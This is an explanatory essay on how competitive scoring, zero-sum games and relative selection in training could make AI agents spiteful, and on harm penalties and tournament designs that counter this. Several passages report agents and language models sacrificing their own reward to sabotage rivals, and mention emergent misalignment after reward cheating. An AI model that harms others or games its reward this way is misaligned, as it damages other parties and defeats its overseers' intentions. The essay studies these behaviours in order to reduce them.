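Economists test for spite with money-burning games, in which people can pay to destroy somebody else's earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), each token a participant spent destroyed 5 of another person's tokens, so spending 20 destroyed that person's entire 100-token bonus. Participants knew that nobody gained from this. A selfish player would spend nothing, while a player with β above 1/5 would destroy the whole bonus. In general, anyone who pays c only to make another player lose d reveals a β above c/d. However, the experimenters chose targets who had earned their bonus by looking up a language model's answer. Participants may therefore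 have destroyed the bonus because they thought it was undeserved, which is closer to vengefulness than to general spite.

When harming others doesn't lower a player's own payoff, any β above zero makes the player do as much harm as possible. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, repeatedly let people harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves, and the victims could not tell that anyone had chosen to harm them. Most people did either no harm or the maximum. A linear weight predicts this pattern, but an experiment in which harm costs nothing cannot show how large the weight is.

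In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) found that captive chimpanzees knocked food away from a chimpanzee that had stolen it from them, but not from one that had merely ended up with it. This distinguishes retaliation from general spite, but the chimpanzees may have been deterring theft rather than taking revenge, because a thief that loses its food might steal less in future.

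People who punish may also be trying to get ahead. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, conclude that punishers often want to equalise payoffs or raise their own relative to the target's, rather than to take revenge or deter. An experimenter can rule out this motive by making punishment cost the punisher as much as it takes from the target, which leaves the gap between their payoffs unchanged.

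*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on a choice of this kind. In one version, a model chose among four allocations, with its own points first and a peer's second: (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6). A selfish player takes the first. A player with β above 1/6 gives up a point to cut the peer's score from 7 to 1, and one with β above 3/4 takes the last, which leaves both below zero. Across the tests, some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others maximised their own points. But the prompts described a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model could reasonably have concluded that its rank mattered, in which case it gave up points as a means to a better rank.

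The same difficulty arises with agents that learn in a game. If training rewarded an agent for its lead over a rival, sabotage in that game is no evidence of spite. An experimenter has to put the agent in a game where only its own points count, against a rival that cannot respond, and see whether it still gives up points to do harm. The agent must also be able to observe which scoring rule applies, or it may carry on as before. Adding a second button that takes away the same number of the agent's points but harms nobody would identify agents that press buttons at random.

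### How training might produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which training might select for a spiteful motive.

Spite can serve as a commitment. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, they crash and get 0. A selfish driver who expects the other to hold its course will swerve, because 1 is better than 0. A spiteful driver with β above 1/4 won't, because swerving is worth 1 − 4β to it, which is less than the 0 it gets from crashing. A selfish opponent who knows this will swerve, and the spiteful driver earns 4. Training could then favour spite because of its effect on opponents, even though the agent itself would want the harm for its own sake. But two such drivers crash, and the advantage exists only if opponents can tell that the driver is spiteful.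 Macé and colleagues acknowledge that, in models of this kind, selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them.

An agent might also learn spite from people. If it learns from demonstrations by someone who often retaliates without benefit, a preference for retaliation will fit the data well. Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to do others serious harm is rare in humans. The results of Kimbrough and Reiss suggest that spite is more common when the harm is small, anonymous and free to inflict. Imitation matters mainly for systems that learn from human data, such as language models, because an agent trained from scratch on only a game's reward has no human behavior to copy.

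Spite could also arise because training generalises badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection by defecting for ever. If the threat works, nobody defects, so the punishment never happens during training and cannot be made milder. An agent may then punish far too harshly if somebody later defects. A harm penalty would not help much, because it applies only to harm that agents do during training.

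Relative scoring is the last and most direct route to harmful play. When training selects the highest-scoring agent in each group, an agent can raise its chance of coming first by lowering another agent's score, so training rewards harm.

### Scoring and sabotage

Suppose an agent and its rival have 10 points each, and either can sabotage the other. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's score by 1 point and the victim's by 4.

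| | Agent's points | Rival's points | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the agent does | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Only the rival does | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Both do | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under absolute scoring, sabotage lowers the agent's reward by 1 point whatever the rival does. If the agent's reward is its lead over the rival, sabotage always raises it by 3. Two agents that maximise their leads will therefore both sabotage. Each loses 5 points, but the lead is the same as if neither had sabotaged, so the damage would not show in the win rate.

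A harm penalty of w per point lost by the rival changes the gain from 3 to 3 − 4w, so it stops the sabotage only when w is above 0.75. Some spite can remain above that threshold, because the lead puts a weight of −1 on the rival's points and the penalty changes this to −(1 − w). With w = 0.8, the agent still gains 0.2 for every point the rival loses. It would not give up 1 point to make the rival lose 4, but it would do so to make the rival lose 6. The negative weight disappears only when w reaches 1.

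If only the result counts, sabotage helps an agent when it changes who wins. If sabotage takes 1 point from the agent and 4 from its rival, an agent with 10 points can overtake a rival with 12 and lead 9 to 8, but it would still lose to a rival with 15, by 9 to 11. The incentive to sabotage is therefore strongest in close contests.

The incentive for spite weakens as the number of rivals grows. If an agent's reward is its lead over the average score of four rivals, lowering one rival's score by 4 points lowers the average by 1. If the agent also loses 1 point by doing this, its reward doesn't change. With two rivals its reward would rise by 1, and with five it would fall by 0.2.

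### Spite in small populations

Evolutionary theorists reached a similar result for populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better and spread. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) showed that in a finite population, a player using such a strategy acts to raise its own payoff and lower its competitors' payoffs. He called this behaviour "spiteful" and found that it grows stronger as the population shrinks. It is instrumental by the definition used here, because a strategy gets ahead by lowering the others' payoffs.

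Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, explains that such players behave as if each were maximising its own payoff minus the average payoff of everyone else. He also considers populations divided into separate games. If N players play in groups of n, the other members of a player's own group make up a fraction (n − 1)/(N − 1) of everyone else. Only their payoffs respond to what the player does. When the players meet in pairs, a lone saboteur improves its relative position by

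−1 + 4/(N − 1),

which is 3 in a population of two, 1 in a population of three and 0 in a population of five. In a very large population almost nothing is left of the benefit, and the saboteur simply loses a point.

A strategy can spread in this way even if it harms those who use it. In one of Ireland's examples, a player with a new strategy gets −1 and its opponent gets −10, while two players in another game get 2 each. The other three players average −2, so the player with the new strategy is above average and the strategy can spread. Ireland doubts that the players in the other game would copy a losing player. If a new strategy has to earn at least 0 to be copied, this one fails. A developer who ranks agents could similarly require a minimum absolute score, which would rule out the most self-destructive sabotage.

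Pursuing relative success can leave players worse off. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) analyses a contest in which two groups of n players fight over a prize worth Q to each winner, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The evolutionarily stable effort per player is Q/(4n − 2), whereas players who maximised their own payoffs would spend Q/(4n). With one player on each side and a prize of 100, the stable effort is 50 each, compared with 25 for selfish players. The odds are even in both cases, so the higher effort reduces each player's average payoff from 25 to zero. Konrad and Morath also find that spite towards the rival group can be stable when nobody can observe it, so in a small population spite can spread without serving as a commitment.

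A large population does not prevent spite if selection happens match by match. In the standard model of evolution, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average, and Morgan and Steiglitz point out that this rules out spite. In their alternative, selection depends on how much more a player earns than its current opponent. The saboteur is then 3 points ahead after each meeting with a non-saboteur, however many players there are. A developer who keeps the winner of every match and discards the loser selects agents in this way.

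### Rewards that subtract the opponent's

Game developers sometimes put a negative weight on the opponent's reward on purpose. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, used PPO to train agents for a video game in which two teams of three skate around an arena and score goals. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty scaled by a multiplier. This is the reverse of a harm penalty, because it penalizes a team for its opponents' success.

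The multiplier, which corresponds to β, made a large difference to how the agents played. With the full penalty, which made the rewards zero-sum, the agents were cautious and defensive and never tried for goals worth several points. With half the penalty, they often tried for such goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they quickly learned to score them but took longer to learn to defend. Iskander and colleagues compared playing styles and points scored, not the win rates of the three versions against one another, so their results don't show which weight wins most often. They mention that, without penalties, self-play helped to prevent the two enemy teams from collaborating, so the negative weight evidently also helped to make the teams compete.

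OpenAI did something similar with OpenAI Five, its system for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the developers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. They did this to make the rewards zero-sum, since only one team can win. In both games, the negative weight reflects a conflict that is already in the rules.

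Sharing rewards among teammates can make sabotage worthwhile even when its effect is averaged over five enemies. OpenAI used a parameter called team spirit to set how far teammates shared their rewards, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). Suppose a hero could give up 1 point of reward to reduce one enemy's reward by 4, which would lower the enemies' average by 0.8. With a team spirit of 0, the hero bears the whole loss and ends up 0.2 worse off. With a team spirit of 1, it bears only a fifth of the loss and ends up 0.6 better off. The sabotage benefits the hero when team spirit is above 0.25.

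### Removing the incentive

Macé and colleagues suggest several ways to make training less favourable to spite:

- Developers could give agents some reward for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke conflict so that they can penalise spiteful behaviour there.
- They could select agents on absolute performance instead of relative performance.
- They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities, and drop games like Chicken.
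- They could filter data from human demonstrations and tell the demonstrators what behaviour to show.

The sabotage example supports selecting agents on absolute performance, which turns the saboteur's gain of 3 into a loss of 1 without any penalty. It would not stop harm that raises an agent's own score, such as the theft in the previous section, which gained the thief 3 points. Rewarding agents for benefiting others works only if that reward is weighted heavily enough. Developers can do without zero-sum games only if they find other tasks that teach the same abilities. Macé and colleagues don't name any such tasks, and they make an exception for safety methods that need opponents, such as debate.

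They add the condition that researchers must be able to demonstrate that reducing spite does not significantly harm competitiveness. They don't define competitiveness, which in writing on AI safety usually means how capable and useful a system is compared with the alternatives. For a game-playing agent, a fair test would at least include its win rate against strong opponents that have no penalty. They also consider whether less spiteful agents would get worse deals from rivals, and expect this effect to be small.

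In tournaments, organisers can sometimes remove the incentive for spite without changing the agents' rewards. Caspar Oesterheld, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players occasionally get the chance to reduce their opponent's score by 100 points, undetected and with no loss to themselves. A player who wants only points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

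Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and organisers rank it only within its own. A saboteur then loses its point without overtaking anyone, because it doesn't compete for rank with the players it harms. This design yields less information because each strategy faces fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each would meet about 20 instead of the 39 in a full round robin. Outsiders could also restore the incentive for sabotage by publishing a combined ranking, so organisers might have to limit what they reveal about scores.

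Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much yourself. The problem also shrinks as the number of entrants grows, since a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their meetings are effectively zero-sum however many others take part. Dividing the entrants works because the ranking creates the conflict, so it cannot help in a race or a football match, where the aim is to beat the opponent.

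### From the reward to the motive

A negative weight in the reward may not leave an agent spiteful after training. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) describes studies of children, which it says are not strong evidence. Younger children tended to maximise their own payoff even in games that favoured relative payoff, while older children understood better which kind of game they were in. An agent could also learn to tell these games apart and harm others only when the scoring rewards it, which would not be spite.

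It could also learn a general preference for harming others. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported investigating whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, makes models spiteful in other settings, but it had not yet published the results.

It is just as uncertain whether penalising harm removes an agent's spite. An agent that stops sabotaging may have learned to avoid harm in general, or only the kind that the penalty measures. Research on language models gives some reason for caution. The Center's review describes work on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on examples of narrow bad behaviour, such as cheating on a task's reward, become malicious more widely. In one case study, this happened even though the training data showed no bad behaviour. A model's behaviour in training is therefore an unreliable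 guide to what it has learned.

Macé and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies might not change an agent's motives. If motives that form early in training tend to last, developers would have to predict which ones training produces and how they become the agent's final goals. If early motives don't matter, a reward that encourages less spite helps only if, after training, the agent still pursues what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers are not confident of success in either case, but they think some of the changes may be easy enough to be worth making anyway.

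An experimenter can check part of this by placing agents trained with and without the penalty in a game new to both, where each can give up some of its own reward to harm another player but gains nothing from the harm. If only the agent trained without the penalty does so, the penalty has probably reduced spite. If neither does, any drop in sabotage during training was in instrumental harm, and there may have been no spite to remove.

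## How the competitive structure of a game changes what a penalty does

A harm penalty that changes behaviour in one game can have no effect in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty weight of 0.5 is enough to make two defectors cooperate. In chess, an agent that puts the same weight on its opponent's result should play exactly as before. The effect depends on how far the players' interests conflict, which splitting their payoffs into two parts shows.

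### A shared part and an opposed part

Let A be the agent's environment reward and B its rival's, and define

C = (A + B)/2 and Z = (A − B)/2.

Then A = C + Z and B = C − Z. Both players receive the shared part, C, while one player's gain from the opposed part, Z, is the other's loss. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game has exactly one such split.

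In an example of the split, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they divide the customers equally.

| First vendor, second vendor | Profits | Shared part C | Opposed part Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
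| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

If the agent puts a linear weight w on its rival's reward, its training reward is

A + wB = (1 + w)C + (1 − w)Z.

The penalty gives more weight to the shared part and less to the opposed part. At w = 0.5, the shared part has three times the weight of the opposed part. At w = 1, only the shared part is left. The spiteful reward, w = −1, keeps only the opposed part, so the agent tries to maximise its lead.

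### Zero-sum and common-interest games

In a zero-sum game, C is always zero, so the training reward is (1 − w)Z. A weight of 0.5 halves every reward but doesn't change which policies earn more than others, so the agent should inflict the same losses and win as often as before. At w = 1, every outcome is worth zero and the agent has no reason to prefer winning. Above 1, it earns the most by losing. The same holds if the payoffs always add up to some other constant.

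In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a multiple of the players' total payoff to each player's own. They note that this doesn't change Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, because the total is always zero, whatever the multiple.

In a common-interest game, Z is zero and the penalty multiplies every reward by 1 + w, which doesn't change the best policy either. An agent that hurts its partner already hurts itself equally, so no penalty is needed to discourage harm.

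The limit of w = 1 assumes that the players have equal stakes. A game is strictly competitive if the players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over them, in opposite orders. According to *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022), Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that in such a game one player's payoff is a constant minus a positive multiple λ of the other's. Without the constant, the agent's training reward is (1 − λw)A, so the penalty has no effect until w reaches 1/λ. If the rival loses 2 points for every point the agent gains, a weight above 1/2 is enough to make the agent try to lose.

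The split works for any number of players, as Kalai and Kalai note in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011). With n players, C is the average reward, and an agent that gives every other player the same weight has a training reward of

(1 + (n − 1)w)C + (1 − w)Z.

The penalty therefore has just as little effect in a zero-sum game with many players, if it weights harm to each rival equally. Unequal weights may merely shift the harm onto the rivals with the lowest weights.

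### Draws and one-sided penalties

A one-sided penalty, which counts only the rival's shortfall below a reference point, can change play even in a zero-sum game.

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) distinguishes win-or-lose games, where the only payoffs are +1 and −1, from chess-like games, which also have draws worth 0. Suppose the reference point is 0. A win leaves the rival 1 point below it, so the agent receives 1 − w for winning and still receives −1 for losing. The agent prefers winning if w is below 2. In a win-or-lose game, an agent that prefers winning maximises its chance of a win, so a one-sided penalty below 2 has no effect.

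Draws change this. Suppose the agent can either take a draw or play on, with a probability p of winning and 1 − p of losing. Playing on is worth

p(1 − w) − (1 − p) = p(2 − w) − 1,

and a draw is worth 0. The agent therefore plays on only if p is greater than 1/(2 − w). Without a penalty, it needs a better than even chance of winning. At w = 0.5 it needs a chance above 2/3, and at w = 1 it gains nothing even from a certain win.

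Suppose an agent can either force a draw or play on, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. Without a penalty, it plays on and earns 0.2 on average. With w = 0.5, playing on would earn −0.1 on average, so it takes the draw. Its win rate and loss rate in such positions both fall to zero. An experimenter who measured only losses might conclude that the penalty had made the agent stronger.

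The agent is cautious here because the reference point lies between the rival's best and worst results. If the reference point is instead 1, the rival's payoff when it wins, a draw also counts as harm. A win, a draw and a loss are then worth 1 − 2w, −w and −1 to the agent. These values are evenly spaced, as they were without a penalty, so the agent again plays on whenever its chance of winning is above one half.

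### From competition to cooperation in Pong

An early experiment on the video game Pong shows what a one-sided penalty can do when it applies to both players. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two independent agents to play from screen images. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action.

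In the ordinary game, the scorer receives +1 and the other player −1. Tampuu and colleagues kept the −1 and lowered the scorer's reward in steps from +1 to −1. This gives the same rewards as a one-sided harm penalty with w equal to 1 minus the scorer's reward, though they didn't present it that way. The game is zero-sum at w = 0 and common-interest at w = 2, where both players lose a point whenever either misses.

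| Scorer's reward | Equivalent w | Paddle hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.6 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 1.25 | 5.2 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 1.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 2 | 655 | 393 |

The clearest early change was that agents at w = 1 had stopped choosing to serve. This fits the calculation for draws, since waiting is worth 0 and even a guaranteed point is worth no more. The scorer has to serve to restart play after a point, and agents that never choose to serve take a little over 400 frames to do so, through the random actions included in training and testing.

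Between evenly matched players, each point is worth −w/2 to each player on average, which is a loss at any positive weight w. Tampuu and colleagues report that their agents overestimated future rewards, and they suggest that more accurate estimates might have produced cooperation with a smaller change to the scorer's reward.

As w increased, rallies became shorter before they became longer. Up to w = 1.5, no rallies were longer than those in the competitive game, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the agents couldn't learn to cooperate. At the two highest weights, the agents sometimes hit the ball straight across the screen indefinitely. The averages come from ten games after training, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The agents also played only against partners with the same reward, so the results don't show how a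 penalised agent would fare against an ordinary one.

### Other ways a penalty can affect a contest

A penalty can cover harm that the payoffs leave out, such as damage to cars in a race scored by finishing order. Its effect on winning then depends on whether the agent has a harmless strategy that works equally well. Suppose that ramming raises an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. With payoffs of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, ramming raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.2. If ramming does 1 unit of damage, a penalty weight above 0.2 stops it and lowers the agent's win rate to 50%. If the agent could win just as often without ramming, any positive weight would stop the ramming without lowering the win rate.

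In the sabotage example from the previous section, if each player's reward is its lead, sabotage raises the agent's reward by 3 and lowers its rival's by 3. A penalty on the rival's lost reward therefore has no effect below w = 1. The earlier penalty took effect at w = 0.75 because it was based on the 4 points that the rival lost.

Other contests look zero-sum because only one player can win the prize, but the players also pay for their own efforts. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if each player's payoff differences between its own strategies are the same in both. They show that a contest with a fixed prize and costly effort is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Selfish players would therefore play the two games in the same way, but penalised players would not. If v is the prize, p the agent's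 chance of winning it and c the cost of its effort, the part of its training reward that it can influence is

(1 − w)pv − c.

The penalty makes winning worth less to the agent but leaves the cost of effort unchanged, so the agent puts in less effort. In the contest that Konrad and Morath analysed, with one player on each side and a prize of 100, two selfish players spend 25 each. If both have a penalty weight of 0.5, they spend 12.5 each, and each still wins half the time. If only one has the penalty, in equilibrium it spends about 11 and its rival about 22, and its chance of winning falls from one half to one third.

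A penalty can also affect learning even if it leaves the best policy unchanged. Developers often add an entropy bonus to the training objective, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random so it keeps exploring. If the penalty halves the game rewards and the developer doesn't adjust the bonus, the bonus counts twice as much relative to those rewards.

With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the best policy for a single choice picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). Suppose there are two actions, one worth 0.2 more than the other, and τ is 0.1. The agent picks the better action 88% of the time without a penalty, 73% of the time at w = 0.5 and 55% of the time at w = 0.9. It wins less because it plays more randomly, although the penalty gives it no more reason to spare its rival. Multiplying τ by 1 − w removes this effect.

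*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* finds that two standard families of learning algorithms behave the same way in a zero-sum game and in games equivalent to it, provided the learning rates are suitable. A change in results after rescaling may therefore come from the training settings.

### Where motives are mixed

In a mixed-motive game, a penalty can change the best policy because the shared and opposed parts pull in different directions. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting lowers the shared part by 1 and raises the opposed part by 2, whatever the other player does. The gain from defecting is

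2(1 − w) − (1 + w) = 1 − 3w.

This turns negative at w = 1/3, the threshold found earlier from the payoffs.

In a zero-sum game where defecting takes 1 point from the other player, a selfish agent gains 1 by defecting, as in the previous game, so the two games are strategically equivalent. But in the zero-sum game, the penalty changes the gain to 1 − w, and the agent keeps defecting until w reaches 1. Watching selfish agents defect therefore cannot show how they would respond to a penalty. The experimenter also has to know how many points the other player loses when an agent defects.

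The hot-dog vendor example shows that the threshold can differ between players. Two selfish vendors both go to the beach and make $400 in total. If the second moved to the airport, it would lose $20 and the first would gain $300, so the second moves if its weight is above 1/15. Their total profit then rises to $680, although all the benefit goes to the first vendor. If the first vendor left the beach instead, it would lose $60 and the second would gain $100, so the first needs a weight above 0.6 to leave.

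A higher weight isn't always better. When both vendors have a weight between 1/15 and 0.6, the only equilibrium is the one worth $680. Above 0.6 there is a second equilibrium, in which the first vendor goes to the airport, the second goes to the beach, and they earn a total of only $440. Neither would move alone, because joining the other vendor would hurt that vendor too much.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study this problem for whole classes of games. They compare the total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost. In congestion games, where players choose routes or other resources that become more costly as more players use them, the worst-case ratio with linear costs is

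(5 + 4w)/(2 + w).

The ratio for the worst equilibrium rises from 2.5 at w = 0 to 3 at w = 1, while the upper limit on the ratio for the best equilibrium falls from 2 to 1. Caring more about others can therefore make a good outcome stable without ruling out a bad one. In a simpler class, where every player chooses one resource from the same list, even the worst pure equilibrium improves, from a ratio of 4/3 to 1. These figures are for the worst game in each class, and a typical game may have lower ratios.

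Mixed populations can have a similar problem. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) considers road networks in which some drivers care only about total congestion and the rest only about themselves. He finds that in one class of networks, altruistic drivers can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. The worst case occurs when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic.

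### Thresholds and gradual effects

Apt and Schäfer measure how hard it is to align the players' interests. They add α times the total payoff to every player's reward, and define the game's selfishness level as the smallest α that makes some outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. For two players, this corresponds to w = α/(1 + α). In the prisoner's dilemma above, α is 1/2, which again gives w = 1/3.

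Some games have an infinite selfishness level, meaning that no weight below 1 is enough. An example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. Selfish firms produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. At w = 0.5 they produce about 3.4 each and earn 17.6 each. They reach the joint maximum of 18 each only at w = 1, when they produce 3 each.

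The penalty works gradually here because the firms can reduce their output by any amount. An experimenter who expected a sharp threshold could miss a real effect. It also matters who counts as a victim, because the firms do each other less harm, but the price their customers pay rises from 4 to 6, and those customers are not players in the game.

### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) express the required weight as the share of its own reward that a player can keep. Each player keeps a proportion s and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperating is still the best choice whatever the others do. With two players, the reward after this exchange is

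sA + (1 − s)B.

Dividing by s gives the linear form with w = (1 − s)/s. In the prisoner's dilemma, s* is 3/4, so w is 1/3. In Chicken, with the payoffs from the previous section, s* is 2/3, so w is 1/2.

The method of Willis and colleagues requires total reward to rise whenever a player switches from defecting to cooperating. Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt fails this condition because the players' total falls from 6 to 4 when one of two hare hunters switches to stag. Willis and colleagues use a different stag hunt, for which s* is 2/3.

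With more players, s* can fall even if the weight needed for each victim stays the same. Willis and colleagues extend the prisoner's dilemma to three players by having each cooperator split 3 points equally between the other two. s* falls from 3/4 to 3/5, but a player that keeps 3/5 of its reward gives 1/5 to each of the others, so it still weights each of them 1/3 as much as itself. In another version, each cooperator gives all 3 points to one neighbour. If players exchange rewards only where their actions affect one another, they can each keep 3/4. A designer who knows whom an agent can hurt could likewise set a moral weight for those victims alone.

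### Estimating the level by training

For larger games, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the level by training agents. Willis and colleagues used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some of the seven agents spend time cleaning a river. Externality Mushrooms has five agents and several kinds of mushroom. Some kinds reward other agents as well as, or instead of, the agent that eats them.

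The researchers first trained single agents with PPO and then added players one at a time, with each agent keeping all of its own reward. This gave the agents a chance to learn selfish habits. The researchers then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They took s* to be the largest value at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

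| Game | Players | Self-interest level s* | Weight on each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Chicken | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – |

In Commons Harvest, the average total reward jumped from 295 when the weight on each other player was 1/3 to 540 when it was 2/5. The estimate for Clean Up is less certain. The researchers counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, so a weight of 2/5 failed with a p-value of 0.06. Under the usual threshold of 0.05, it would have passed, and Clean Up would have had the same range as Commons Harvest.

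The estimates also depend on the agents' earlier training. When the researchers introduced the exchange to agents that had never met other players, slightly smaller weights also led to cooperation, though more slowly. Agents that have already settled into selfish play may therefore need a heavier penalty than new ones.

Exchanging rewards differs from a harm penalty in who ends up with the reward. In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean the river full time and picked no apples, but it received a share of the others' rewards. A harm penalty with the same relative weights would give an agent the same reason to clean but no share of the others' rewards, so its environment reward would be zero however well the group did.

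In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones, and the game is not the social dilemma it appears to be. When PPO trained all five agents together from the start, they failed to learn this and ate red mushrooms. They learned it when the researchers added players gradually, because with fewer players each agent gets a larger share of a green mushroom.

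## What guilt terms do when every agent has them

Many experiments on guilt terms give every agent the same term. This setup favours the penalty in a mixed-motive game, because an agent that avoids harming others never faces an opponent that doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two such agents can both earn more than two selfish ones. Several studies have tested whether learning agents reach similar outcomes in more complicated games.

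### Restraint in one game, fines in another

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with the two inequity terms, guilt for being ahead of others and envy for being behind. They used A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of each agent (here 24) play at the same time and train one shared policy. Their two games, Cleanup and Harvest, resemble the Clean Up and Commons Harvest games of the previous section. In both, an apple is worth 1 point. An agent can also fine another by hitting it with a beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

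In Cleanup, each episode starts with so much waste in the river that no apples grow until an agent leaves the field to clean it, but the new apples go to whoever is in the field. In Harvest, an apple has a 5% chance per step of growing back if at least three apples are nearby, a 0.5% chance if one is, and no chance if none are.

| Game | Guilt term, all five agents | Envy term |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement over selfish agents | No improvement |
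| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

Guilt worked in Cleanup by making agents restrain themselves. An agent that is ahead can quickly shrink its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high. Envy didn't help. An envious agent can fine those ahead of it, but fines don't directly make cleaning more attractive.

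In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples unpicked. Which agent is ahead depends partly on where the apples are, so the guilt penalty is a noisy signal of whether an agent has taken too many. Envy worked because envious agents fined those that took too much, when and where they did it, and the others learned to take less. With an envy weight of 5, which gave the best results, an agent that trails one of its four companions by 10 apples incurs a penalty of 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points per step. Giving up 1 point to take 50 from that companion is then well worth it.

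The best guilt weight was only 0.05, but the penalty adds up because it compares running totals, and a lead stays in those totals for many steps. If the totals fade by 4% per step, for example, an agent that gets one apple ahead of everyone else loses 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 points over time, which is more than the apple is worth.

The guilt and envy terms also helped by penalizing agents immediately. Taking too many apples rewards an agent at once but hurts the group only later, so agents have trouble learning that one causes the other. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared. In Harvest, agents policed overharvesting effectively only when the envy penalty coincided with it.

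Cleanup and Harvest may also have favoured different terms because, according to Hughes and colleagues, early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Guilt deters defection only when enough agents already cooperate. Suppose that in the short run cooperators earn c and defectors earn a larger amount d. If a share x of a large group cooperates, a defector earns x(d − c) more than the average. If guilt subtracts k times that lead from the defector's reward, defecting becomes worse than cooperating once kx is above 1. At k = 2, more than half of the group must already be cooperating. Punishment, by contrast, can teach restraint only if there are defectors to fine.

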